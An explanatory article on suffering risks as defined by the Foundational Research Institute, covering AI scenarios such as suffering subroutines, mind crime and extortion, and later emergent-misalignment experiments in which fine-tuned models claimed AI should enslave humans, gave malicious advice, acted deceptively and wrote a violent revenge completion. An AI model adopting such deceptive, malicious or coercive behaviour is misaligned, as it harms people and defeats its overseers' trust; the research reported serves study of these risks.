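# Suffering-risk scenarios from the Foundational Research Institute (2017)

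## What a suffering risk is

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history. The idea grew out of the study of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The best-known existential risk is human extinction. Writers on s-risks focus instead on futures in which minds survive, or new kinds of mind come into being, and very many of them have terrible lives. Most of their scenarios involve advanced AI and the settlement of space.

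Two 2017 texts from the Foundational Research Institute, a small research group in Berlin, set out the case. Max Daniel wrote the essay *S-risks* (2017) for readers new to the subject, using notes from a talk given that June at a Boston conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) for academics, and it appeared in a special issue of the journal *Informatica*. The *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (Carey, Maas, Watson and colleagues, 2017) uses Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system whose mental abilities far exceed those of people in nearly every field that matters.

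### The institute and its forerunners

The institute began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It started as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. Gloor wrote in *Our Mission* that its purpose was to find out how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future, including non-human animals and possible artificial minds. The staff also held that even large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, a view that belongs to suffering-focused ethics.

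In March 2020 the group, by then in London, renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for the scope of its work. It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to connect the word with direct charity or activism. The group became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and Daniel has been a trustee since September 2021, according to its *Trustees' report* (2024). According to its *About us* page, the group now aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, though reducing involuntary suffering remains its main ethical concern.

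The idea was several years old by 2017. Brian Tomasik had posted essays on utilitarianism since 2006, and in July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name the future institute, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, later revised several times), he estimated a chance of about 70 percent that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They objected that Bostrom's category groups extinction with futures full of suffering, although many value systems would rank the latter as far worse.

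### Outcomes worse than extinction

Daniel opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade uploads, human minds that run as software, to control their owners' smart homes. One upload, Greta, lives in a small device and refuses to work. Matt speeds up time inside the device so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

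Daniel says outright that Greta's story is not an s-risk, because she is a single mind. He uses the story for two of its features. The first is artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences, including suffering. The second is that Matt doesn't want Greta to suffer, only to obey. In the talk transcript, *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, Daniel turns the story into an s-risk by asking the audience to imagine that Greta's confinement lasts for the rest of her life and that a large population of uploads across the universe shares it.

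Those two changes correspond to the two axes of a grid that Bostrom drew up in *Existential Risks* (2002). Scope is the number of people at risk, and runs from personal through local to global. Intensity, which Daniel calls severity, is how badly each of them fares. Bostrom used two levels, endurable and terminal, which gives six boxes, with existential risks in the one for global scope and terminal intensity. Sotala and Gloor add a third level, "hellish". Their version, without the local row, looks like this:

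| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Bostrom included a hellish level in a 2013 chart but left it empty, which Sotala and Gloor take to imply that extinction was still the worst outcome. Their evidence that some outcomes belong at that level starts with individuals. In a 2016 survey by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, most hospital patients with severe illness rated certain conditions as worse than death, among them incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. As Sotala and Gloor point out, these are judgments made in advance, and people who live with a condition may see it differently. Sotala and Gloor give more weight to voluntary euthanasia, where people act on the judgment. This evidence supports the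 personal row, but extending it to whole civilizations is an analogy that needs concrete scenarios to back it up.

Daniel also extends the scale for scope. Extinction takes away all future human generations, whereas the worst outcomes on his map affect all sentient life in the universe. An outcome can be severe enough to count as an s-risk without involving torture. Daniel points to hens in battery cages, whose lives many people think are so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence, and describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

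The extra column also changes the assessment of AI risk. Earlier writers had mostly worried about failures of alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want. In the usual scenario, a misaligned AI kills everyone as a side effect of some other project. In a variant, some form of humanity survives, but the AI runs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Both futures have a value of about zero, whereas a hellish future has a negative value whose size depends on how many minds are in it.

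### The 2017 definition and its three kinds of outcome

Daniel defines an s-risk as the risk of an event that would cause severe suffering "on a cosmic scale", far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. Sotala and Gloor's definition is the same, except that they write "an astronomical scale". The definition doesn't depend on probability, so a risk with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening can still be an s-risk. As a separate claim, all three writers argue that the real chances are high enough to matter.

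A future population could be so large that a small fraction of bad lives would be enough to meet the high bar for a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds (a one followed by 25 zeros) and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies.

They also distinguish three kinds of outcome, using a deliberately crude calculation. A mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0, and a mostly unhappy life as −1. If H people are mostly happy and U mostly unhappy, the total is H − U.

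- An *astronomical suffering outcome* occurs when, at some point in time, a fraction of the population endures hellish suffering and that fraction is large enough to outdo all the suffering in Earth's history. H − U may still be hugely positive.
- A *net suffering outcome* occurs when U is greater than H at some point in time. By this calculus it would be better if nobody existed at that moment, though later happy generations might tip the balance back.
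- A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* occurs when U is greater than H over all the people who will ever live.

A future can fall under several of these headings or under the first alone. As an invented example, suppose that one star has 10^25 minds, and that one in a million spends its whole life in hellish conditions while the rest are mostly happy. That makes 10^19 suffering minds. By 2020, people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. At that rate, it would take more than 140 million years to reach 10^19. If we leave wild animals aside, this is an astronomical suffering outcome. Yet H − U is 10^25 − 2 × 10^19, or 99.9998 percent of the highest possible score, so the outcome is nowhere near net suffering. It is also not pan-generational net suffering, provided that the proportion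 stays the same in later generations and that happy and unhappy lives last equally long.

That last proviso is needed because the third category counts lives across all of history. If someone kept creating simulated minds, making them suffer and deleting them within a day, those minds could be a minority on every day and still outnumber happy beings overall.

The calculus also ignores intensity, so a gloomy life and a tortured one both count as −1. Sotala and Gloor's definition of a net suffering outcome sets no minimum size, so a world of a thousand people, six hundred of them miserable, would qualify. Only the first category requires an astronomical amount of suffering. The other two depend on the balance of suffering and well-being, so they amount to s-risks only when the population is very large.

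The pan-generational case also requires that things never recover. One possible cause is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence acting as a singleton could prevent almost any outcome it opposed. Depending on its goals, it could end suffering that would otherwise continue or cause suffering that nobody else could stop.

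### Where the definition strains

Althaus and Gloor give an example that separates s-risks from existential risks. A future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. If the unhappy individuals suffer severely, this would be an s-risk by the 2017 wording. But happy individuals would outnumber them ten billion to one, so it is hard to maintain that the civilization has lost its potential. Althaus and Gloor accept that it has only in the weak sense that things would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too.

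Daniel's title presents s-risks as "the worst existential risks", and the text calls them a subclass of existential risk. In June 2019 Daniel revised the essay to concede that some s-risks may fall outside that class. The example is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the happiness outweighs the suffering, this universe could be humanity's full potential, and so an s-risk but not an existential risk, but a person who gives suffering enough extra weight will call it an existential catastrophe. The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* draws existential and suffering catastrophes as overlapping circles, and Daniel's title is accurate only for the overlap. The post adds that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, almost any future with suffering left in it might count as an existential catastrophe.

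A second difficulty is that neither of the 2017 texts estimates how much suffering has existed on Earth so far, and any estimate depends heavily on which animals one counts. The institute's own ethics included non-human animals, and Althaus and Gloor write of the "vast amounts of misery" that evolution has produced among wild animals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^18 small wild creatures capable of suffering have died every year for 100 million years. Earth's total is then 10^26 lives, and the 10^19 suffering minds in the example above are one ten-millionth of it, too few to count as an s-risk. The same one-in-a-million proportion around a hundred billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, would give 10^30 suffering minds, which exceeds Earth's total by a factor of ten thousand and would again count as an s-risk. Head counts are a poor measure, since an insect's death and decades of solitary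 confinement differ in length and probably in intensity. Still, uncertainty about whether insects can suffer makes the 2017 threshold uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

### The later definition

In December 2019 the institute was still using the old wording but warned that it might change. It has since defined s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significant means "significant relative to expected future suffering". Daniel's essay now has the new definition in a note at the top and the old one in the body.

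Expected suffering is the average suffering across possible futures, weighted by their probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts only "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control over. Without this restriction, vast suffering in some unreachable part of the universe could make every risk on Earth look insignificant.

The star with 10^19 suffering minds is an s-risk under the old wording if wild animals are left out of Earth's total, but it may not be under the new wording. If there is a 1 percent chance of a future with 10^32 suffering minds, and suffering in all other futures is negligible by comparison, expected future suffering is 10^30 minds. The star accounts for one hundred-billionth of that, too little to be an s-risk under the new wording. Even Althaus and Gloor's 10^25 unhappy beings would account for only one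 part in 100,000, although their article still presents that case as an s-risk a few lines below the new definition.

Gloor explained the change in a comment under *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants have occasional headaches could count as an s-risk. This made it sound as though someone ought to prevent the utopia, and readers had told the institute that they found this off-putting. The headache example fits the 2016 wording, which lacked the word "severe", better than the 2017 wording, but rare, agonizing illnesses would raise the same problem for both. Gloor also argued that if the label covers things that even people strongly focused on suffering would not prioritize, it makes s-risks in general seem unimportant.

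The new wording also has problems. Suppose a catastrophe with 10^30 suffering minds is almost certain to happen. Expected future suffering already includes nearly all of that suffering, so the catastrophe would barely raise the expectation when it happened, and on one reading it would not count as an s-risk. Comparing the future with the catastrophe to the future without it fixes this, but whether an event is an s-risk still depends on beliefs about unrelated events. If researchers become convinced that a much larger disaster is likely, a smaller one can stop being an s-risk even though nothing about it has changed.

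## How advanced AI could cause suffering on this scale

Daniel argues that a universe full of suffering could come about by accident or through conflict, and that evil intent is only "a tiny part" of the worry. He grants part of the objection that such a specific outcome would require someone to aim for it. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, or that humans will deliberately create suffering AIs in large numbers.

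Daniel gives two examples of accidents. The first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", or unable to communicate in written language, and their makers might cause very large numbers of them to suffer without noticing. The other example is the paperclip maximizer, a standard thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. Such an AI might run simulations containing sentient beings to study paperclip production, or to estimate its chances of meeting aliens who could interfere. It might also create worker programs that learn from suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

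Conflict is the remaining route. Agents competing for the same resources may use tactics that destroy more than they gain, and these can cause suffering that every party would rather avoid. Matt's treatment of Greta is a small example, because Daniel defines evil intent so narrowly that even deliberate torment counts as conflict if its purpose is obedience.

Sotala and Gloor sort their scenarios by the role a superintelligence plays. Two could arise in a world where nobody can stop them, and a well-designed superintelligence acting as a singleton could prevent both. The other three could come from a superintelligence itself.

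### Outcomes a superintelligence could prevent

Competitive pressure could create a large population of suffering workers. Sotala and Gloor take this scenario from Bostrom, who imagined an economy in which most minds are uploads that work without pause. Employers would presumably copy the most productive uploads. If anxious or miserable minds turned out to be more productive than contented ones, they would come to make up most of the population.

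Nobody in this economy needs to want the suffering, and many might object to it. Sotala and Gloor borrow the blogger Scott Alexander's point that in arms races and similar contests, people who refuse to sacrifice their values lose out to people who do. For example, nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, yet no country has an incentive to do so.

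In *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy of brain emulations, or uploads, the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where most uploads work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Most are temporary copies that exist only until they finish a short task. Hanson still expects them to be mostly happy. Sotala and Gloor answer that this depends on a happy coincidence between what pays and what feels good. But Bostrom's darker version also depends on a coincidence, and Sotala and Gloor offer no direct evidence that misery would make an upload more productive.

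They argue more broadly that a good life needs many things to go right at once, while a single failure can ruin it, so changes that ignore welfare will tend to make things worse. They also cite research showing that people on average never fully recover their well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. However, they also mention a study in which slum dwellers in Calcutta reported more life satisfaction than one might expect, although life satisfaction is not the same as freedom from negative feelings. All these findings concern brains shaped by evolution, and whoever designs or selects uploads could make them react more or less strongly to bad events. A change that removes everything humans value may also leave a world without any feeling, which would be worthless but not an s-risk.

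In the second preventable scenario, new technology makes cruelty easier, and some people do want the suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that many societies have treated public cruelty as entertainment, from Roman gladiator fights to the torment of animals in the Middle Ages, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer severely. A future society with similar attitudes could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to torture them, or keep slaves whose injuries it could always heal.

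An online game is the example that most easily reaches an astronomical scale. Players of today's games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If the opponents were sentient and a sizable part of the population played, the victims could outnumber everyone else many times over. For this to happen, the public would have to tolerate the practice, no authority could be able to forbid it, and the characters would have to actually suffer. Game studios only need characters that behave convincingly, so the scenario depends on whether such characters would also have experiences.

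### Outcomes a superintelligence could cause

A superintelligence with a large project would probably need helpers, such as worker robots or programs without bodies. Helpers that suffer while serving its goals are called suffering subroutines. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behavior in a wide range of animals. Because evolution produced it, they suggest, pain may be the simplest way to control behavior. A superintelligence that found pain the most efficient means of control might build it into its helpers. Empathy restrains humans to some degree, but it evolved among creatures that had to get along with one another, and a singleton, which has no equals, might lack it.

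Such workers might also have no positive emotions to offset the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escaping when afraid, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activity that builds skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy might have little use for workers who build up resources of their own, so it could give them the capacity for fear but not for joy.

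One reader of Daniel's essay objected that pain may be only evolution's substitute for a calculation that an artificial agent could do directly. If so, workers that compute which outcomes to avoid might take fewer resources to build than workers that suffer. The objection is strong because evolution can only modify existing animals, whereas a designer can start afresh. Sotala gave it some support in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), leaning toward the view that pain can occur without suffering. People with pain asymbolia report that they recognize pain but don't mind it. If a warning signal can work without distress, even a completely callous AI might have no reason to create distress. It would have no reason to avoid creating it either, so the remaining question is whether suffering is a by-product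 of the design that takes the fewest resources.

Mind crime is harm done to sentient beings inside an AI's simulations or computations. An AI might simulate humans in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroy them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, partly to estimate how often intelligent life arises elsewhere, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

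Research simulations alone would have to run on a very large scale to reach the 2017 threshold, since one faithful rerun of Earth's history would only match the suffering that has already occurred on Earth. An AI studying how often evolution leads to intelligence would have a reason to run the simulation many times. But it would also have a reason to use simpler models wherever they gave the same answer, and simpler models are less likely to contain anything that suffers.

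In flawed realization, an AI gets human values mostly right, but an error ruins the result. A paperclip maximizer has no particular reason to create minds, whereas an almost aligned AI might fill the universe with them, and the error would affect them all. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a system that learns its values from humans could give too much weight to a value that people have put above relieving suffering. In Victorian London, for example, opponents of anesthesia in childbirth argued that it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A flawed learning process might also pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

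The scenario requires a particular kind of error, because an AI that misunderstood beauty or friendship might produce a dull or strange future rather than a hellish one. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that their fictional example of a flawed utopia, a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, doesn't seem to contain enormous suffering.

### Pathways to suffering subroutines and mind crime

Sotala and Gloor list several ways in which an AI could come to create suffering subroutines or commit mind crime:

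| Pathway | The AI's goals or situation | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | It cares only about humans, or about minds that are similar enough | Both |
| Indifference | Alignment has failed, and it puts no value on avoiding suffering | Both |
| Uncooperativeness | It maximizes happiness minus suffering and makes no allowance for other value systems | Suffering subroutines |
| Extortion | It is in conflict with an agent that wants to prevent suffering | Mind crime |
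| Unrestricted private control of computation | Its creators have told it to give every living human a planet or galaxy, with no rules | Mind crime |

Only the indifference scenario requires alignment to fail completely. An anthropocentric AI could serve humanity faithfully and still mistreat its own worker programs, just as people who treat one another well still eat factory-farmed meat.

The uncooperative AI has a moral theory that counts suffering as bad, but it is unwilling to delay colonizing space to prevent it. Bostrom once suggested that every second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose the AI takes this figure literally and could design robots that don't suffer if it spent another year on them. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the delay would lose roughly 3 × 10^21 lives. If each potential life counts as +1 and each suffering robot as −1, as on Sotala and Gloor's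 scale, the AI should send the suffering robots at once as long as there are fewer than 3 × 10^21 of them. This conclusion depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss equal to a life of misery, which many moral views reject.

Extortion differs because the AI needs its victims to suffer, or at least needs its opponent to believe they will. The AI creates sentient minds and threatens to torture them unless the opponent gives in. The threat works only against an agent that cares about suffering. If the opponent gives in at once, the victims may not be harmed, so the worst outcomes occur when the opponent refuses and the AI carries out the threat.

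The same reader of Daniel's essay doubted that there would be anyone to extort, arguing that if the first superintelligence quickly becomes a singleton, a world with several competing AIs will be short-lived or never come about. Sotala found this plausible but not obvious, and replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and yet have formed a civilization with many centers of power. The comparison shows that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to unity, but it is weak evidence about a case where one AI gets far enough ahead to stop others from appearing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala described two ways a rival could exist. Several projects on Earth might reach superintelligence at about the same time, or an AI expanding into space might eventually meet another, which could happen even if Earth produces a singleton.

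Private control of computation makes ordinary human malice a risk again. Sotala and Gloor think that handing out planets without rules would "practically guarantee" that some owners used them for widespread cruelty. If eight billion people each owned a planet and one in a million was a sadist, sadists would own 8,000 planets. Daniel may be right that few people want to create suffering on a vast scale, but a few would be enough if the AI gave them the means and nobody was allowed to intervene.

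### From accident to malice

In the 2018 interview, Sotala agreed with the host that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause astronomical suffering through malevolence. The group's later work has moved away from that position. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses mainly on suffering that an AI creates deliberately.

This overlaps with Daniel's third route, since an AI that tortures simulated minds to carry out a threat does so deliberately. The group's earlier experimental agenda concentrated on such conflict. The new one adds spite, sadism and punitiveness (an inclination to punish), which don't require conflict. Daniel had put an AI that wants suffering for its own sake in the "tiny part" and had given much more attention to accidents, which aren't a primary concern of the 2026 agenda.

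In the agenda, the group gives no probabilities and doesn't argue that accidents have become less likely. One reason for the change is that powerful humans with malicious traits have caused great suffering, and the group thinks that powerful AIs with similar traits could bring about something much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. Another is that no path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so the group looks for research that would be useful in many scenarios, and malicious traits can already be studied to some extent in today's AI systems. The group still studies conflict as a separate subject. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the group's theoretical work is on ways for AIs to bargain without catastrophic conflict, while its experiments are on undesirable "personas" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

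A persona here is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. A model learns many personas from this text, and its developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. Training the model into one bad habit might bring out a persona that has that habit, along with the persona's other traits.

### Experiments on emergent misalignment

Something like this does happen. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, including Niels Warncke, who now leads the group's experimental work, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models. This meant giving the finished models further training, here on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. According to the abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the resulting models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in reply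 to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and found that it disappeared when the requests in the training data were for insecure code to use in a computer security class.

How often this misalignment occurs depends heavily on the questions, the model and the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original team found a rate of 20 percent on eight questions it had picked for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both very large. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), however, a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after researchers trained it on wrong advice about cars,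 careers or education. Before that training, over 95 percent of its answers had been aligned.

Malicious behavior can appear as a side effect of training on data that contains nothing obviously harmful. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained models on statements of unpopular taste, for instance in music and architecture. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time on average, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. This weakens Daniel's case for setting evil intent aside, which assumed that an AI would want to cause harm only if somebody had built it to.

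It is much less clear that these models have a malicious character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for one in GPT-4o. Strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", made the model more or less misaligned. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports mixed results from fine-tuning a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, the model nearly always said that a description of a misaligned AI fit it better than a description of an aligned one. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it always chose the aligned description, even though it gave at least one harmful answer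 in ten tries to between 65 and 97 percent of the test questions.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the training also damages a model's ability to play any character well. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. The share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19 percent before fine-tuning to 73 percent after training on insecure code, compared with 48 percent after training on secure code. A model that has partly lost this ability can be dangerous, but it is unlikely to show the steady sadism that the 2026 agenda describes.

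The tests also measure something much broader than a wish to cause suffering. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly, which is misaligned but not sadistic. An example from Schreiber and Goldstein comes closer to punitiveness. They had models complete a sentence about how they would treat someone who had betrayed their trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life before shooting them.

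The models in these experiments only produced text in response to prompts; they had no resources to command and no means of creating other minds. Their bad behavior was also easy to remove or avoid. Wang and colleagues eliminated it with 200 examples of harmless training data, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 percent of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared, so developers could stop training earlier. To cause astronomical suffering, a malicious trait would have to survive all later training in a system powerful enough to act on it across a vast population. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) describes the group's approach as something of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and accepts that superintelligent AIs may have personas that human intuition cannot grasp.

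## How likely such outcomes are

Daniel claims that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". In the abstract of their paper, Sotala and Gloor describe the probability of s-risks as "comparable" to that of extinction. Neither text gives a figure for either probability. Daniel means extinction caused by AI, while Sotala and Gloor write of extinction in general. In the body of their paper, they argue only that several s-risks have a "reasonable probability", which is a weaker claim. They don't specify which of their three kinds of outcome they are comparing with extinction. This matters because an astronomical suffering outcome can occur in a mostly happy future, so it takes much less to bring one about than to make most lives bad.

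Daniel's first reaction was that worrying about suffering on a cosmic scale is absurd when humans can't even get to Mars. In response, the essay cites a finding from psychology that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the likelihood of events without precedent. The same habit can make people who have just heard Greta's story overestimate the likelihood, because they can easily recall an example. Since intuition is a poor guide either way, the case for worrying has to rest on its premises.

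Daniel gives four reasons to think such outcomes could happen. Machines could be capable of suffering. Superintelligent AI could be developed, and with it the means to settle space. Suffering can occur without anyone wanting it, as in most wars and factory farms. And it could come about in many separate ways, so small probabilities add up. Daniel spends little time on superintelligence because people who worry about AI-related extinction already take it seriously.

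### Whether machines could suffer

According to Daniel, few current philosophical theories of the mind rule out artificial sentience. One way to achieve it might be whole brain emulation, the technology behind uploads, for which researchers have drawn up a roadmap. In the question session of *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, someone asked why an uploaded brain should matter morally, and Daniel answered with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a chip that does the same job, and the patient seems clearly no less sentient. They then replace the other neurons one at a time until the whole brain is silicon. The same information processing continues throughout, and it is hard to name the point at which people should stop caring about the patient.

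*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposing view, biological essentialism, which holds that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on certain biological structures or on processes such as metabolism. An essentialist can say that the patient's experience fades as chips replace neurons. The patient's reports couldn't refute this, because chips that do the neurons' job would produce the same reports whether or not the patient felt anything. The thought experiment also concerns copies of brains. If it works, it shows that uploads could suffer, but a worker program that an AI designed from scratch might share none of the processing that makes humans suffer.

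Another questioner asked why a superintelligence would create minds that suffer rather than minds with no feelings either way. Daniel pointed to machine learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, using signals of how well it is doing. Daniel didn't claim that the learning algorithms of 2017 suffered much, but worried that later systems, with more capacity for sentience, would still learn from rewards and penalties. This argument gives a reason to expect such signals to persist, but it doesn't show that an AI feels anything when it gets a low score.

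Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness and suffering a "major question mark". The simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely it is that an indifferent AI would happen to run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, suffering subroutines may be rarer.

In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued that the Foundational Research Institute had no way of settling such questions. Johnson criticized Tomasik's version of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Tomasik compared asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat from is really a table, because both answers depend on where people choose to draw the boundary. Johnson objected that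 two people who agree on this can't resolve a dispute about what suffers. Tomasik believed that animals suffer extensively, while Yudkowsky, whose theory of mind was similar, was confident that they weren't conscious at all. On Johnson's argument, if people can't use the theory to settle whether monkeys suffer, they have little chance of settling it for a new kind of AI. Johnson also argued that no objective fact determines which computation a physical object is carrying out, so that even a shaken bag of popcorn simulates a person's torture under a contrived enough interpretation.

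Sotala, speaking personally, replied that calling this the institute's metaphysics wasn't quite accurate. Sotala doubted that suffering was impossible to define objectively, and had three papers in preparation or review, none of which assumed the view. Daniel told Johnson privately that the concept of a table has the same supposed problem, and that nobody minds when talking about tables. Functionalism doesn't require vagueness, since a precise enough theory of what suffering does in a mind would provide objective criteria for it.

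These replies show that the research could go ahead without Tomasik's metaphysics, but they don't supply the missing criteria. Little depends on whether a borderline object counts as a table, so vagueness there is harmless. But an s-risk is much more probable if simple programs can suffer than if only human-like minds can.

### What specialists expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. They told respondents to consider only digital minds that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as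 much as a typical human.

The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates of the chance of this happening were 4.5 percent by 2025, 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median for 2040 also varied by profession, from about 50 percent among the specialists in digital minds and in AI to 35 percent among the philosophers and scientists and 15 percent among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the US public both expected the chance of AI with subjective experience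 to reach 50 percent by 2050.

The figure of 4.5 percent by 2025 is also relevant to whether AI systems are already sentient. It is consistent with what Fernandez and colleagues concluded a year earlier, that the AIs of the time were probably not conscious. But it excludes systems with less than a human's capacity for welfare, and one respondent found it "pretty plausible" that the leading language models have small, scattered experiences. Others suspected that people keep raising the standard for calling a system conscious. Systems that would have seemed conscious if they had appeared suddenly ten years ago arrived so gradually that few people reconsidered.

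Fernandez and colleagues compare four cases, based on whether AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are. They rate the case where AIs are conscious but society believes they aren't as the worst. This resembles Daniel's accident scenario involving "voiceless" minds, except that these minds might speak and not be believed. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim that they had experiences or deserved rights, and expected the public to underestimate these minds' capacity for welfare.

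### Whether many routes make a comparable risk

The argument from many routes comes from Althaus and Gloor's article for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI with alien values and no compassion would cause vast suffering if even one activity that furthered its goals involved it. Each scenario may be improbable, yet the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. People tend to underestimate such chances, and in experiments they have even rated the chance that at least one of several events happens as lower than the chance of a particular one of those events.

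Ten independent routes to such an outcome with a 1 percent chance each give a combined chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. But if each has a chance of one in 100,000, the combined chance is only about one in 10,000. Counting routes therefore isn't enough without an estimate of how likely at least some of them are. The routes also aren't independent, because nearly all of them need machines that can suffer and a civilization big enough to run such machines in astronomical numbers. If there is a 30 percent chance that both conditions hold, the combined chance of the routes that need them can't exceed 30 percent, however many there are. Extinction can also happen in many ways, so the same reasoning raises the estimated probability of both extinction and astronomical suffering.

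An invented example shows where an s-risk probability comparable to that of extinction would have to come from. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone, and a one-in-twenty chance that such an AI then creates astronomical suffering. The chance of both is 0.5 percent. The familiar extinction scenarios need "few additional assumptions" to become s-risks, as Daniel says, but each assumption lowers the probability. The other 90 percent includes futures in which people survive and mistreat digital workers, or serve an AI that cares only about humans. If one in twenty of all the futures in that 90 percent goes badly enough, they add 4.5 percentage points, and the total is 5 percent, half the extinction risk. On these numbers, most of the s-risk lies in futures where humanity survives, which the paperclip maximizer example doesn't cover.

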